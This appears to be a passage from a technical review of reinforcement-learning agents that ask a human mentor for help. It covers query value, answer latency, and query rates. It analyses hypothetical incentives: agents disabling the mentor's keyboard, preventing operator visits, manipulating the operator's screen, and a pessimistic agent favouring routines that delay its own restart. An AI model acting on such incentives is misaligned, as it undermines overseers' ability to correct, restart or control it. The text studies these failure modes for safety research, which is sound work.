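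*Active Reinforcement Learning* (Krueger, Leike and colleagues, 2016) studies agents that must give up some reward to see what an action earned, as when a person has to judge each result. Suppose action A is known to earn 0.5 per step, and action B earns either 0.4 every step or 0.6 every step, with equal probability. With 100 steps left, the agent can try B once and ask what it earned. If the answer is 0.6, the agent keeps choosing B and gains 0.1 on each of the other 99 steps. Otherwise it returns to A. The answer is worth 0.5 × 9.9, or 4.95 units of reward, so the agent should ask if doing so takes away less than that. In realistic problems this value is very hard to calculate, and the paper relies on heuristics. Because the agent asks only after acting, the answer can correct a mistaken goal but can't keep the agent out of a trap.

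Neither approach helps if the agent can interfere with the reward signal. Cohen and Hutter suggest, in an informal argument about the operator's keyboard, that pessimism would discourage such interference. However, they advise readers to demand more rigour from reassuring arguments like this one than from worrying ones.

### Waiting for an answer

In all four models, the world does not change until the mentor has acted. Saunders and colleagues measured 0.8 seconds per decision for a person who was already watching a slow game of Pong. A car at 108 km/h travels 24 metres in that time, and a passenger who has to look up from a book will take longer. None of the four designs specifies what the agent should do if no answer comes. The pessimistic agent depends most on an answer, because it always asks when every plan has a worst case of zero, and it then has no acceptable action of its own.

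A person can serve as mentor only if the queries come slowly enough to answer. In the earlier example with one-dimensional states, the distance-based agent made about 32,000 random queries in a million steps. At one step per second, the mentor would get a question about every half minute, day and night, for eleven and a half days. With ten-dimensional states, the bound is more than one question every two seconds.

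Queries about unfamiliar situations come in bursts, while random queries arrive at a predictable rate. If a thousand self-driving cars meet the first snow of the winter on the same morning, and each asks the same mentor one question that takes ten seconds to answer, the last car waits almost three hours. The cars could share a memory so that one answer served all of them, but the theorems cover only a single agent.

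Plaut and colleagues argue that asking for help is practical where AI systems already work alongside people, as in a car with a backup driver.

### Whether the agent gains by avoiding or provoking queries

In Mentee and the pessimistic agent, a formula outside the agent's plan decides when to query the mentor. Mentee looks for the policy with the highest expected reward, and the pessimistic agent looks for the one with the best worst case. Both assume that they will follow that policy on every later step, so their plans don't account for being interrupted by a query.

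Suppose routine A earns 0.6 per step when the agent acts, but leads to situations in which the agent queries the mentor half the time, and the mentor earns only 0.2. Routine B earns 0.5 and never leads to a query. Routine A averages 0.4 once queries are counted, so an agent that foresaw its own queries would choose B to avoid the mentor. Mentee ignores future queries when it plans, so it compares 0.6 with 0.5 and chooses A. This loses some reward but leaves Mentee with no incentive to avoid queries. It would also have no incentive to provoke them if the mentor earned 0.9, although an agent that foresaw its queries would. The loss disappears over time because the query probability tends to zero.

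Kosoy's agent plans as though it will never ask the mentor, and the distance-based agent doesn't plan at all. None of the four agents is penalized for asking.

These arguments cover the mentor only as a source of actions, but a human mentor is also part of the world that the agent can affect. If the operator who answers the queries also walks through the plant and sometimes turns the output down, Mentee may learn that these visits reduce its reward and plan to prevent them. It can also influence the operator, for example by controlling what appears on the operator's screen, if it expects the operator's reaction to bring more reward.

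Trained agents can acquire the motives that the four designs lack. Danesh and colleagues, like Lin and colleagues, subtract a penalty from the reward for each call for help and train the agent on the total. Suppose the penalty is 0.1, and acting alone carries a 1 in 1,000 risk of an accident that would reduce the reward by 50. The expected loss from acting alone is 0.05, less than the penalty, so a perfectly trained agent will not ask. The size of the penalty determines how much danger the agent accepts to save the mentor's time. An agent whose mentor gets more reward than it does might also learn to bring about the conditions in which the mentor helps.

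### What "change is useless" means

Cohen and Hutter derive a corollary about motives, which they call "fairly trivial", from their theorem on unprecedented events. They define an event as possibly useful to an agent if, in some possible future, the agent could cause the event and still expect some value from then on. With the same probability as in the theorem, no unprecedented event that the theorem covers is possibly useful to the pessimistic agent. This again follows from the world-model in which all reward stops once the event has happened.

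Suppose an agent has never disabled its mentor's keyboard. An ordinary reward-seeking agent might disable it as a step towards some other goal. The pessimistic agent can't count on any outcome of disabling it, so doing so has no worst-case value, whatever the goal. Designers don't have to foresee this danger, provided that recognising the event takes no more computation than the model class allows and the pessimism level is close enough to 1.

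Like the theorem, the corollary doesn't cover the steps that lead up to an event, or events that have already happened. If a technician once unplugged the keyboard to clean it and rewards continued, the agent may see a use in unplugging it again.

The corollary also doesn't show that the agent will accept change brought about by others. In the world-model that stops all reward, reward stops no matter who causes the event. Suppose an operator plans to restart the machine for the first time, and the agent's set contains a model in which reward ends at the first restart. With γ = 0.99, a routine that leads to a restart in 100 steps keeps 63% of its value in that model, while one that delays the restart to step 300 keeps 95%. If both routines have been used before and earn about the same, the agent prefers the one that delays the restart. It is unlikely to lock the door to keep the operator out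 if nobody has ever locked it, because that would also be unprecedented, but it may use familiar means to keep things as they are.

The operator can remove this motive by restarting the machine once at the beginning. If rewards continue afterwards, the model that predicted their end has a posterior of zero. To do this for every change the agent should tolerate, the designers would have to list those changes in advance, but the design was meant for people who can't list in advance what might go wrong.
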